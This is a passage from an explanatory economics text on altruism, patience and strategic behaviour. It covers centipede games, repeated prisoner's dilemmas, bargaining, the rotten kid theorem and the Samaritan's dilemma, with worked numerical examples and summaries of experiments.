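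*An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, by Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, tested whether altruism was the reason for passing. The two pots start out equal, and each pass moves a quarter of one pot into the other, so the total never grows. Passing gives the other player a chance to gain only what the first player loses, so no imperfect altruist should pass for the other's sake. Selfish players should also take at once. But the first player passed in more than half of these games, according to Engineering & Science.

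Altruism can't explain this result. The three researchers proposed a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. Everyone knows that others make mistakes, so a player can gain by passing in the hope that the next player will make one. The model fitted both experiments, and Palfrey concluded that there was no need to assume any altruists. Altruism could still play a part in the centipede results, however. Mistakes and altruism can also reinforce each other, because a selfish Ann needs a 1/7 chance that Ben will pass to make passing worthwhile on move 3, whether he would do so by mistake or out of altruism.

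### Finitely repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

To separate reputation from altruism, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) compared people who played the same partner repeatedly with people who changed partners every round. The reputation model predicted behaviour in the repeated games well. But people who couldn't build reputations also cooperated, and their cooperation had not declined after 200 single rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputations were "well-deserved", because a significant number of people really were altruists.

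Cooper and colleagues made a similar comparison and judged the reputation model less favourably. In their game, T, R, P and S were 1000, 800, 350 and 0 points, and each point added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of winning a dollar. Forty people played 20 single rounds with different partners, matched so that no choice could affect a later partner's behaviour. Another 30 played ten single rounds for practice and then two games of ten rounds, each with a fixed partner.

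| Setting | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Single rounds, first ten | 38% |
| Single rounds, last ten | 22% |
| First ten-round game | 52% |
| Second ten-round game | 57% |

Cooper and colleagues estimate from the last ten single rounds that 12 to 13 percent of people are altruists. The estimate is rough because it rests on five people, out of 40, who cooperated more than half the time. The researchers model altruism as a fixed warm glow from cooperating, not as an altruism weight. With these payoffs, the temptation threshold is 0.25 and the fear threshold is 0.54, so someone with an altruism weight between the two would behave much like their typical altruist, who wants to cooperate only with people who cooperate.

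Neither theory alone fits the ten-round games. In the reputation equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculate, cooperation starts at almost 70 percent and falls below 10 percent by round 5. In the experiment, it stayed above 50 percent until round 9, and almost a quarter of players still cooperated in round 10, when a reputation could no longer benefit them. Only 3 of the 30 pairs behaved entirely as the reputation theory predicts.

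If the cooperation came from altruists alone, only pairs of altruists would keep cooperating after round 1. More than 70 percent of people would then have to be altruists to produce the cooperation rates in the experiment. But with so many altruists, selfish players would also want to cooperate until near the end. A model with both real altruists and selfish imitators did better but still matched only about 30 percent of pairs.

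These experiments leave open whether people eventually learn to defect from the start. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-examined earlier studies and added a new experiment. Backward induction predicts defection in round 1 whatever the payoffs and the number of rounds, but both had a large effect on how much people cooperated at first. With experience, people who had established cooperation began to defect earlier, as backward induction would suggest, but this unravelling could be very slow.

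### Looking only a few moves ahead

Backward induction requires players to think through to the end of the game, and many people may not. *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) models players who look only a fixed number of moves ahead. The game has no last round, and players take turns choosing an action, which stays in place until their next turn. A player forecasts the next few moves for each available action, then chooses the action with the best average payoff over those moves. In a limited-forecast equilibrium, these forecasts are correct, including those for actions the player doesn't choose.

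*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) offers an explanation of how shortsighted players could learn to forecast so well. Players start with many possible forecasting rules and lose confidence in those that fail. They also occasionally choose an action by mistake, which lets them find out what happens after moves they would normally avoid. As mistakes become very rare, play almost always settles into a limited-forecast equilibrium.

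Suppose both players copy each other's last choice in the 8–4 game with alternating moves and a discount factor of 0.9. Ann would stick to this rule only if she prefers to cooperate when Ben is cooperating and to defect when he is defecting. The table gives her payoffs over the stretch that she considers.

| How far Ann looks | Ben is cooperating: cooperate / defect | Ben is defecting: cooperate / defect |
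|---|---|---|
| No further than her own move | 8 / 10 | 0 / 4 |
| Ben's next move | 15.2 / 13.6 | 7.2 / 7.6 |
| Ben's next move and her own | 21.7 / 16.8 | 13.7 / 10.8 |

If Ann doesn't look beyond her own move, she always defects. If she looks as far as Ben's next move, she is willing to punish defection, so she follows the copying rule and the two can cooperate indefinitely. If she looks one move further, she still wants to cooperate with a cooperator, but she would rather make peace with a defector than punish him. Copying is then no longer an equilibrium, though some more complicated rule might still sustain cooperation.

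Altruism can undermine the copying rule in the same way. If Ann looks only as far as Ben's next move, an α of 0.05 is enough to make her forgive a defector. Impatience has the opposite effect. If she looks two moves ahead, copying works for discount factors between about 0.37 and 0.62, but not for higher ones.

This agrees with *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel 1998), where players have only a vague and changeable idea of what lies beyond their horizon, and cooperation may be easier to sustain when they are not too patient. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel 2001) shows that, with this kind of uncertainty, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may always cooperate but can never settle into defecting all the time.

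In the centipede game, however, short foresight doesn't help selfish players if their forecasts are correct. On move 3, Ann needs to look only one move ahead to see that Ben will take, so she takes first. On move 2, Ben needs to look only one move ahead to see that Ann will take, so he takes. Ann can predict this on move 1, so she takes and the game ends immediately.

Short foresight can sustain cooperation in such a game only if players overlook the end or misjudge what others will do. Suppose two selfish people play the 8–4 game for ten rounds and use grim trigger as if the game were endless, until they notice the end with two rounds to go. They cooperate for eight rounds and then defect twice. Someone who noticed the end one round earlier could gain 2 by defecting first. *Three steps ahead* finds that evolution can limit foresight despite this advantage. If players sometimes, but not always,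 observe each other's foresight, a mixture of people who look one step ahead and people who look three steps ahead can be stable, and they cooperate early in the game.

### Telling short foresight from altruism

Someone who passes on move 2 of the centipede game might be an altruist, a selfish player imitating one, or someone who hasn't thought about move 4. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models players who are unsure how far ahead their opponents see. A farsighted selfish player might then also pass in the hope that the other player hasn't foreseen the end of the game. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) analyzes sequential games using a model in which people differ in how deeply they reason.

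Making the game longer does little to distinguish these explanations. If 5 percent of people are altruists and the rest are selfish, everybody passes on the first move of a four-move game and on the first three moves of a six-move game. In both, selfish players start taking when three moves remain. Players who notice the end only at that point could produce the same pattern.

The last move is more informative because Ben has no later moves to predict. If he passes, he gives up $1.60 and Ann gains $5.60, so he must be acting out of altruism, from some other social motive, or by mistake. An experimenter could separate altruism from mistakes by changing only Ann's gain. If her payoff when nobody takes were $4.00 instead of $6.40, the altruism weight needed to pass on move 4 would rise from 0.29 to 0.50. Ben's own loss would stay the same, so a selfish Ben would be just as likely to pass by mistake.

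The same change could reveal how far ahead people look. Lowering Ann's final payoff makes passing less attractive to altruists on move 4, and therefore less attractive to a farsighted Ann on move 3. Someone on move 1 who looks only two moves ahead should not react to the change, at least in their first game, though after several games they may have learned from experience that others now take sooner. Experimenters can also remove the sequence of moves and ask people to choose between $1.60 for themselves with $0.40 for a partner, and $0.80 for themselves with $3.20 for the partner. Anyone who prefers the second division has a reason to pass on move 3 that doesn't depend on foresight.

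People may well be both shortsighted and concerned about others. *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) estimates both traits from laboratory choices and finds that subjects have limited foresight and preferences consistent with a dislike of inequality. These preferences make each round resemble a coordination game, and subjects use the previous round to guide their next choice. They tend to cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after mutual defection, and they act roughly as if they were randomising after a round in which only one player cooperated.

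## Bargaining between players of different patience

In most of the games so far, Ann and Ben have been equally patient. If one of them is more patient, this affects how they divide a gain and also lets them create new gains by trading benefits now for benefits later.

The standard model of the first effect comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Ann and Ben can share a pie of size 1 as soon as they agree how to divide it. Ann proposes a division, and Ben accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, a round passes and he makes the next proposal. They take turns until somebody accepts. Ray (2006) notes in *Binding Agreements I* that an agreement ends the game, so it isn't a repeated game, though it looks like one.

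As in the orchard example, some Nash equilibria depend on threats a player would not carry out, such as Ben's threat to reject any offer below 0.9. We therefore look for a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Let Ann's discount factor be δ₁ and Ben's δ₂. Suppose Ann keeps a share x when she proposes, and Ben keeps y when he proposes. If Ben rejects Ann's offer, he gets y a round later, which is worth δ₂y to him now. Ann offers him exactly that, so x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Combining the two equations gives

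x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

No other share is possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Let M be the most that Ann could get in any equilibrium when she proposes. When Ben proposes, she accepts anything above δ₁M, so he can get at least 1 − δ₁M. Ann must therefore leave him at least δ₂(1 − δ₁M) when she proposes, which means that M can't exceed x. A similar argument shows that she never gets less than x. (Other forms of time preference can allow several equilibria. Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, characterises which preferences leave only one.)

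If both discount factors are 0.9, Ann gets 0.53 of the pie, slightly more than half because she proposes first. If Ben's factor falls to 0.8, she gets 0.71. As rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears but the advantage of patience remains. When rounds are short enough that Ann's discount factor is 0.99 and Ben's is 0.98, she gets 0.67 if she proposes first and 0.66 if Ben does.

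The result depends on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also considers players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of a proportion of the pie. In that case, a proposer who loses even slightly less per round than the other player takes the whole pie.

### What altruism does to a bargainer

Now let Ann have altruism weight a and Ben b, and suppose each discounts their whole utility, including the part that comes from the other's share. If Ann keeps x, Ben's utility is 1 − (1 − b)x. Making each responder indifferent between accepting and waiting, as before, gives Ann a share of

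x = [(1 − δ₂)/(1 − b) − δ₂(1 − δ₁)a/(1 − a)] / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

as long as both players' shares lie between 0 and 1 whoever proposes.

When both discount factors are 0.9 and Ann is selfish, raising b, the weight Ben puts on Ann's payoff, from 0 to 0.2 lowers his share from 0.47 to 0.34. A selfish Ben would lose as much if his discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.84. Altruism weakens Ben's bargaining position because a selfish responder with a small share loses little by waiting, while an altruistic one also minds the delay to Ann's share. Once b reaches 0.47, Ben accepts a share of zero.

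Ben is no worse off in utility, though, because his concern for Ann makes up for the pie he loses. At b = 0.2, his utility is 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.66, or 0.47, the same as a selfish Ben would get. But as in the 6–2 game, he would do better by hiding his altruism. If he passed for a selfish player, he would get 0.47 of the pie and a total utility of 0.58.

When both players have the same altruism weight and the same patience, the proposer's share rises with altruism until, at α = δ, the proposer takes everything. At that point, the responder values the proposer getting the whole pie today as much as getting the whole pie themselves tomorrow.

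This extreme result depends on every slice being equally valuable. If the benefit of a share is instead its square root, extra slices matter less to someone who already has many, and an altruistic Ann may offer Ben more than he would insist on. The table shows her share as first proposer when both discount factors are 0.9.

| Altruism weight of both players | Every slice equally valuable | Extra slices matter less |
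|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Any | 0.50 |

In the last column, moderate altruism makes the division less equal because it weakens Ben's resistance before it makes Ann generous enough to compensate. When α is above about 0.63, Ann chooses the division she likes best, which becomes more equal as α rises. In both columns they agree at once, so nothing is lost to delay.

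Spite has the opposite effect. If Ann is selfish and the slices have equal value, Ben gets 0.56 when b = −0.2. *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) combines the two motives in Rubinstein's game and makes each player's attitude to the other depend on how they feel the other is treating them. This seems more realistic than a fixed weight and could protect an altruist from exploitation. If a mean offer turned Ben's concern into spite, Ann could no longer count on him to accept 0.34.

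### Experiments with delayed payments

Most bargaining experiments imitate delay by shrinking the amount to be divided after each rejection. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, used real delays in payment. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain over $50 in ten games with changing partners. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each rejection postponed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. Each rejection also carried a 25 percent chance that the game would end with neither player receiving anything.

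In the main version, players with weekly delays opened by demanding 54.1 percent of the money on average, while those with monthly delays demanded 52.1 percent. The gap grew to about 3 percentage points in the last five games. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits, and opponents accepted roughly three quarters of opening proposals.

Selfish players would demand about 62 and 58 percent if they had the same discount factors as the students in Kim's repeated dilemmas, 0.90 for a week and 0.87 for a month, and each further delay reduced the payoff by the same proportion. The predicted gap is therefore only 4 points even for selfish players, and the larger discrepancy with theory is that everyone demanded so little. A dislike of being behind could explain much of this. If each player minded every dollar by which they trailed as much as losing 50 cents, the predicted demands would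 be 57 and 56 percent.

Immediate money seems to matter a great deal. When Kim and colleagues postponed all payments by an extra week, both types demanded 53.2 percent on average. In a third version, both players faced weekly delays but only one had to wait the extra week. That player demanded 53.3 percent and the other 51.9 percent. Present bias could produce this difference, because someone who can have money today is eager to accept, so the opponent can ask for more.

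Fairness could also produce this result, because a player who must wait a week might seem to deserve a larger share. Kim and colleagues doubt that fairness fully explains it. If it did, many of the players who could be paid immediately should have offered more than half. Only about 9 percent of their proposals did so in the first five games, and 4 percent in the last five.

Beliefs about patience may matter more than patience itself. Students' own discount factors, measured afterwards, hardly predicted their demands. In an earlier experiment by Paola Manzini, proposers learned their opponents' measured discount factors and essentially ignored them. The delays in the newer experiment were public and easy to compare, which may be why players responded to them. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson, also finds evidence of several motives.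 Its results fit a model in which players adjust their demands shortsightedly from game to game and tend to refuse unfair offers.

### Trading across time

When players bargain over a single pie, their patience affects only how they divide it. When there is a new pie every round, players with different patience can both gain by trading earlier shares for later ones. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that such trades widen the range of payoffs two players can reach.

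Suppose one unit arrives each round. Ann has a discount factor δ of 0.9 and Ben has one of 0.5. Multiplying a player's discounted total by 1 − δ gives their normalised payoff, which is a weighted average of what they get per round. A player who gets the whole unit every round has a normalised payoff of 1. If Ben takes the first unit and Ann takes all the rest, his normalised payoff is 0.5 and hers is 0.9. No constant split can match this, because the two shares would have to add up to 1.4.

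The gain can be even larger when both players are patient but one is much more patient than the other. If Ben's discount factor is 0.9 and Ann's is 0.999, giving him the first 44 units and her the rest yields 0.99 for him and 0.96 for her. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) shows that, with suitable discount factors, players can reach almost any combination of payoffs that each could get separately in a single round. Fujishige and Chen (2013) prove that the range of feasible payoffs generally expands as the game gets longer.

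Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, study the case where nobody can divide the unit or draw lots for it. They prove that when Ann's discount factor is at least 0.5, the most Ben can get jumps as Ann's payoff changes, and that there are such jumps in every interval, however small. Finding a good compromise could therefore be hard even for two people who want one.

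The larger difficulty is that Ben takes his benefit first and must keep his side of the deal afterwards. Suppose they need each other to produce the unit, and each gets 0.2 per round from then on if either stops cooperating. If Ben is selfish, he won't work for nothing after taking the first unit, so Ann must leave him at least 0.2 in each later round. If she leaves him exactly 0.2, he gets 0.6 and she gets 0.72.

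Lehrer and Pauzner show that many trades that look good for both players at the start are unsustainable however patient the players are. To be sustainable, a trade must meet a condition set out by Sugaya (2015) in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*: at every date, each player must expect at least as much from the rest of the game as the others could hold them down to. Dasgupta and Ghosh construct strategies for trades that meet a slightly stricter condition. If someone cheats during the early phase, the others punish the cheater and then return to the point in the plan where the cheating happened, so the cheater still has to carry out that part of the deal.

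Altruism makes Ben's promises in a long deal more credible, although it weakens him when he bargains over one pie. If he works for nothing, he gets b per round through his concern for Ann, compared with 0.2 + 0.2b if he stops, so he keeps his promise once b is at least 0.25. They can then give Ben the first two units and Ann the rest, for a payoff of 0.75 to him and 0.81 to her. If Ben were selfish, giving him 0.75 would leave Ann at most 0.67.

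Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people find such trades. In each round, two players could agree on either of two outcomes, each of which gave one player 6 points and the other 1. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The researchers created differences in patience by giving the players different chances of remaining in the game after each round, and let them chat before they started.

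When both players had a 0.9 chance of continuing, 91 percent of pairs took turns getting the 6 points. When one had 0.9 and the other 0.3, 93 percent traded across time. The impatient player usually took the 6 points for the first three rounds, or sometimes two, and the patient player took them from then on. Even a small difference, 0.4 against 0.3, helped players coordinate, because they could use it to tell who should go first.

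These promises were easy to keep, however, because an impatient player who refused the 1 point in a later round would get 0 instead. The experiment shows that people can recognise a good trade, but it doesn't test harder trades that the impatient player would prefer to back out of.

### One long-lived player and many short-lived ones

Suppose Ann plays the 8–4 game every round, but with a different partner each time. Each partner sees what she did before, plays once and leaves. Ann and her partners can't trade across time, because a partner who makes a concession today won't be there to collect the reward. Ann can't punish a partner afterwards either, so each partner plays the best response to what they expect her to do.

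If the partners are selfish, they always defect, so Ann does too and everyone gets 4. But if their altruism weights are between 1/4 and 2/3, they cooperate when they expect her to cooperate and defect when they don't, so a selfish Ann has a reason to maintain a record of cooperation. If the partners follow grim trigger, she cooperates, as before, when her discount factor is at least 1/3, and everyone gets 8. If their weights are above 2/3, they cooperate whatever she has done, so she defects every time and gets 10 while they get nothing.

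The total is therefore highest when the short-lived players are moderately altruistic, because they are then willing to cooperate but still willing to respond to a bad record. Ann's patience matters only in this middle range.

Partners may also be unsure what sort of person Ann is. Agranov and colleagues trace the study of this problem to 1982 work by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. A selfish Ann can build a false reputation, as in the centipede game, but here she benefits from later partners, who learn from her record.

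### Whose discount factor should an altruist use?

The bargaining formula assumed that Ben discounts Ann's share by his own discount factor, but he could use hers instead. Suppose Ann is selfish and has a discount factor of 0.9, while Ben has a discount factor of 0.8 and an altruism weight of 0.2. Ben gets 0.11 of the pie if he applies his own factor to both shares, and 0.17 if he applies Ann's factor to her share, because he then recognises that waiting hurts her less than it hurts him.

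The discount factor an altruist should apply to another player's payoff depends on why people discount. If they discount because the whole project could fail, that risk affects both players' payoffs, so both players should use the same factor. If Ann discounts because she may not live to enjoy her own payoff, that gives her no reason to discount a payoff Ben will receive even if she dies. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, each player's points stopped counting when that player's own participation ended, so an altruist should have discounted each payoff by the recipient's chance of continuing.

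This also affects which trade counts as best. The researchers measure efficiency by the sum of normalised payoffs, which means the impatient player should take the first two rounds. But an altruist who added up expected points instead would give the second round to the patient player. The 5 extra points in that round are worth 4.5 expected points to the patient player, who has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game, and only 1.5 to the impatient player, who has a 0.3 chance.

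If discounting is just a matter of taste, respecting Ben's wishes can conflict with doing what Ann thinks is good for him. Suppose she can give him $100 now or $150 in a year, and his yearly discount factor is 0.5. He would rather have the $100. If Ann applies her own factor of 0.9, she values the later gift at $135 before multiplying by her altruism weight, so she makes him wait. Respecting his preferences would mean giving him the $100 now, unless she has reason to think his impatience is a mistake he will regret.

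However, using Ben's factor for his payoffs can make Ann's plans inconsistent over time, even though each person's discounting is consistent by itself. Suppose Ann has α = 0.5 and knows that in five years she will be able to keep $1 or give Ben $3. Seen from today, keeping the dollar is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the gift is worth 0.5 × 3 × 0.5⁵, or 0.05, so she plans to keep the dollar. But if she still has the same altruism weight when the day comes, the gift is worth 1.5 and the dollar 1, so she changes her mind. She avoids this if she uses one factor for both payoffs, or if her altruism weight shrinks over time as the original plan implies.

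People's actual choices may not follow either rule. Persson and colleagues describe an experiment by Chopra and co-authors on donations to charity, with delays of up to a year. The experiment measured separately how people discounted their own money and how they discounted donations, but these measurements did not correctly predict how people traded one against the other over time. Chopra and co-authors suggest that people get some satisfaction from making the choice and some from its consequences. Ann feels a warm glow when she decides to give, so she has no reason to discount that part of her satisfaction even if Ben has to wait years for the money.

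## A parent helping a child who can save

If Ben knows that Ann cares about him, he can expect her help, which may change what he does beforehand. Economists have studied this problem mostly in families, so in this section Ann is a parent and Ben is her adult son. Ann is an imperfect altruist, and Ben is selfish unless stated otherwise.

### The rotten kid theorem

In 1974 the economist Gary Becker argued that even a selfish child will act in the interest of the whole family if a caring parent gives money to its members. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, models this as a two-stage game. First, everyone takes actions that determine their incomes. Then the parent sees the incomes and decides how much to give.

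Suppose Ann earns $90,000, Ben earns $10,000, and the benefit of money is its logarithm, as it was for Zoë and her flatmate. Ann then wants Ben to have α dollars for every dollar she keeps, so she gives him enough to bring his share of the family's income up to α/(1 + α), unless he already has more. At α = 0.5 his share is a third, or $33,333.

Now suppose Ben could gain $5,000 in a way that costs Ann $8,000. The family's income would fall to $97,000, and Ann would cut her gift by more than he had gained, leaving him with a third of the total, $32,333. So he turns down the $5,000. For the same reason, he would give up $5,000 of his own income to raise hers by $8,000.

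Ann doesn't need to be very altruistic for this to work. At α = 0.2, Ben gets only a sixth of the family's income, but he makes the same choices. If α is below about 0.18, he takes the $5,000 because Ann's gift is then too small for him to mind losing it.

The order of moves also matters. Becker didn't discuss it, but Jack Hirshleifer later pointed out, citing *King Lear*, that the parent must act last (Dijkstra 2007, *Samaritan versus rotten kid*). If Ann handed over her $23,333 first, Ben would take the $5,000 as well.

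Bergstrom also shows what the children's preferences must be like. The theorem holds in general only if each child's utility can be written as

A(a) × (own consumption) + B(a),

where *a* stands for everyone's actions. B can differ between children, but A must be the same for all of them. The parent can then move utility from one child to another at a rate of one for one, whatever the children have done, so each child wants the total to be as large as possible. If the children could change this rate, one of them might gain by reducing the family's income in a way that made their own utility cheaper for the parent to raise than a sibling's. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) proves the theorem under a weaker condition, provided that the parent shifts help towards the other children when one child's utility becomes more expensive to raise.

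### A child who would rather not work

The theorem can fail if Ben cares about leisure. Suppose Ann earns $60,000 and Ben could earn $40,000 by working all the time. His utility is log(consumption) + log(share of his time left free). Without help, he would work half the time.

If Ann chooses her gift after Ben chooses his hours, he doesn't work at all. Each dollar he earned would raise his consumption by only 33 cents, because Ann would give him 67 cents less. The table compares this with what happens when Ann fixes her gifts beforehand and can't change them.

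| Ann's gift | Share of time Ben works | Ben consumes | Ann consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided afterwards | 0% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Fixed at $19,000 | 26% | $29,500 | $41,000 |
| Fixed at $10,000 | 38% | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the fixed $19,000 to the first arrangement. Ann would like the fixed $10,000 best, but Ben would then be worse off than when he didn't work, because the extra consumption doesn't make up for his lost leisure.

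Here Ann does better by moving first, whereas in the previous example she had to move last. Dijkstra works out when each order lets an altruist reach the outcome they like best. Moving first works if the selfish person's action affects only that person's own payoff, because then the altruist has no side effects to correct. Moving last works if the selfish person can't change the altruist's trade-off between the two players' payoffs.

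### The Samaritan's dilemma

Saving creates the same problem as leisure. Suppose Ben has 1 unit of money now and nothing later, while Ann has 1 unit later. Ben can save without interest, neither of them discounts the future, and α is again 0.5.

If Ben saves *s*, the two of them have 1 + *s* later, and he gets a third of it. His utility is therefore log(1 − *s*) + log((1 + *s*)/3), which is highest at *s* = 0. He consumes 1 now and 1/3 later, and Ann is left with 2/3. (He could save half and live without her help, but he would then consume only 1/2 in each period, which he likes less.)

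Suppose Ann could promise the same 1/3 in advance and refuse to give any more. Ben would save 1/3 and consume 2/3 in each period. Ann would give no more than before, and she would be better off too because she cares about him. Even a promise of 0.2 would leave both better off, with 0.6 for Ben in each period and 0.8 for Ann. But if Ben ignored the promise and spent everything, Ann would want to break it by giving him more.

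James Buchanan named this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which distinguishes a passive version from an active one. Dijkstra explains that in the passive version, the giver's own payoff depends only on how much they give, as Ann's does here. In the active version, the giver also cares directly about what the recipient does, such as whether someone receiving charity goes to work or stays in bed.

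The dilemma appears suddenly as Ann becomes more altruistic.

| Ann's α | Ben now | Ben later | Ann later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Below α = 1/3, Ann's help would be so small that Ben prefers to save for himself. Just above 1/3, he stops saving, and Ann loses a quarter of her consumption. Even if Ann were perfectly altruistic, Ben wouldn't save, because he would still be selfish.

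In *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (1986; journal version 1990), Bruce and Waldman study the two results together. Becker's model has a single period, so it leaves out children who spend too much early to receive more later. Bruce and Waldman add a second period to allow for this.

The two results can conflict. Suppose that Ben can also gain 0.1 later by doing something that costs Ann 0.2. If she gives last, he saves nothing but doesn't harm her, because that would shrink the family's money, of which he gets a third. If she commits herself to giving exactly 1/3, he saves sensibly but takes the 0.1, because harming her no longer reduces her gift. Ann is left with 0.47 and is worse off, even counting her concern for Ben, than if she had made no promise.

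### When the concern is mutual

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, analyse two people who may each care about the other, and show that one can still free ride on the other's concern. Suppose Ben also gives Ann's payoff a weight of 0.5. He now saves only 0.2, because two thirds of what he saves ends up with her. He consumes 0.8 and then 0.4, and Ann gets 0.8. Ann is better off than when he was selfish, but he still spends too much too early. They would both prefer him to consume 0.6 in each period.

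*Blast from the past* (Barczyk and Kredler, 2021) explains that Lindbeck and Weibull also find there can be more than one equilibrium when parent and child choose their savings at the same time. Suppose Ben is selfish again, Ann starts with $100,000 and Ben with $70,000, and both must make their money last for two periods.

| Equilibrium | Ben now | Ben later | Ann in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
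| Ben supports himself | $35,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Ben relies on Ann | $63,750 | $21,250 | $42,500 |

In the first equilibrium, Ann saves only for herself, which leaves too little for Ben to want to depend on her. In the second, she saves more because she expects to help him, which makes depending on her worthwhile. Ann prefers the first and Ben the second. With these preferences, both equilibria exist only when Ben starts with about $68,000 to $76,000. If he has less, he relies on her, and if he has more, he supports himself.

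The same reasoning applies outside families. Lindbeck and Weibull mention a social services office and its client. They also relate their result to János Kornai's idea of soft budget constraints, in which part of an organisation overspends because it expects to be rescued.

### What Ann can do about it

Refusing to help takes what Buchanan called strategic courage. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* shows that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to have it, much as altruists in repeated games are reluctant to punish. Ann may therefore prefer an arrangement that doesn't depend on her being willing to refuse Ben when he is in need.

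To allow for early gifts, suppose Ann also has 1 unit of money now, which she can spend or give away but not save. Everything else is the same as in the first saving example.

| Arrangement | Ben now | Ben later | Ann now | Ann later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann helps only later | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Binding promise of 1/3 later | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Early gift of 0.37 in cash | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
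| Early gift of 0.34, locked until later | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Ben must save half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trustee with α = 0.3 decides | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

**Giving early.** Extra cash here encourages Ben to save. Once he has 1.37, he would rather support himself in both periods than spend down his money and wait for Ann's help. Barczyk and Kredler call such a gift a "shot to autarky", and show that economists had missed it because they used methods that assume people's choices change smoothly with their wealth.

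An early gift costs less if Ben is already close to supporting himself. If he started with 1.3, a gift of 0.07 would be enough, and it would save Ann from giving him 0.23 later. A much poorer child would need a gift that few parents could afford.

Early gifts also work less well over a long horizon. If there is always another period, Ben can spend the gift and come back for more, and a parent who foresees this may not give it. Barczyk and Kredler call this the Prodigal-Son Dilemma. In their two-period model Ben can't do this, because he can choose to save only in the first period.

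**Giving in kind.** Ann could instead put money into a pension that Ben can't touch until later. She would need to give slightly less than she would in cash, because he can't spend it early. The advantage is small because he responds by saving less of his own money, and it disappears if he can borrow against the pension. Being unable to withdraw the money also harms him if he needs it urgently, such as for medical treatment.

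Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that compulsory social security could reduce free riding. If the law makes Ben save half his money, Ann no longer has to support him. This helps Ann, but leaves Ben worse off than when he relied on her. Making him save only 1/3 would not produce the 2/3 in each period that they could reach with a binding promise, because Ann would then give him only 1/9. Compulsory saving also binds people who had good reasons to spend early and people who never expected help.

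Ann could delegate the decision to a trustee who cares less about Ben than she does. A trustee with α = 0.3 would give Ben too little to live on comfortably, so he saves half. Ann prefers this result by her own standards. But the trustee would help Ben less if he were unlucky. If a thief took all his savings, for example, the trustee would give him 0.23, whereas Ann would have given him 0.33. Delegation fails if Ann can overrule the trustee or give Ben money herself.

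According to Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Buchanan similarly recommended, for welfare programmes, an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that keep givers from being personally involved. But an institution differs from the giver in more than how altruistic it is. *Bureaucratic Altruism in International Transfers* argues that when foreign aid passes through agencies and reaches many different people, it can harm recipients in ways besides making them less self-reliant.

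### Evidence on saving and effort

An article in ProMarket claims that the Samaritan's dilemma is common in families, social programmes and international aid, but admits that the evidence is "not always clear". One reason is that people may work less after receiving help even if they aren't trying to attract more of it.

The leisure example shows how large this difference can be. Ben works 50 percent of the time without help, 26 percent with a fixed gift of $19,000, and not at all if Ann decides afterwards. The drop from 50 to 26 percent happens because the gift makes him richer, so he can afford more leisure. Only the drop from 26 percent to zero comes from the Samaritan's dilemma.

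*Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull, 2009) cites a study by Azam and Gubert in Mali, where people who received more money from migrants worked less. The dilemma predicts this, but richer recipients might have worked less anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare gifts of similar size, some fixed in advance and others dependent on how the recipient was doing.

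Alger and Weibull also describe evidence that points the other way. Kohler and Hammel used a 1698 census of Slavonia, in what is now Croatia, to study how many crops families grew. Growing several crops protects a family against the failure of any one of them. After accounting for how far away relatives lived, Kohler and Hammel found that families with well-supplied relatives tended to grow more crops. They had expected these families to take fewer precautions, since they could ask their relatives for help.

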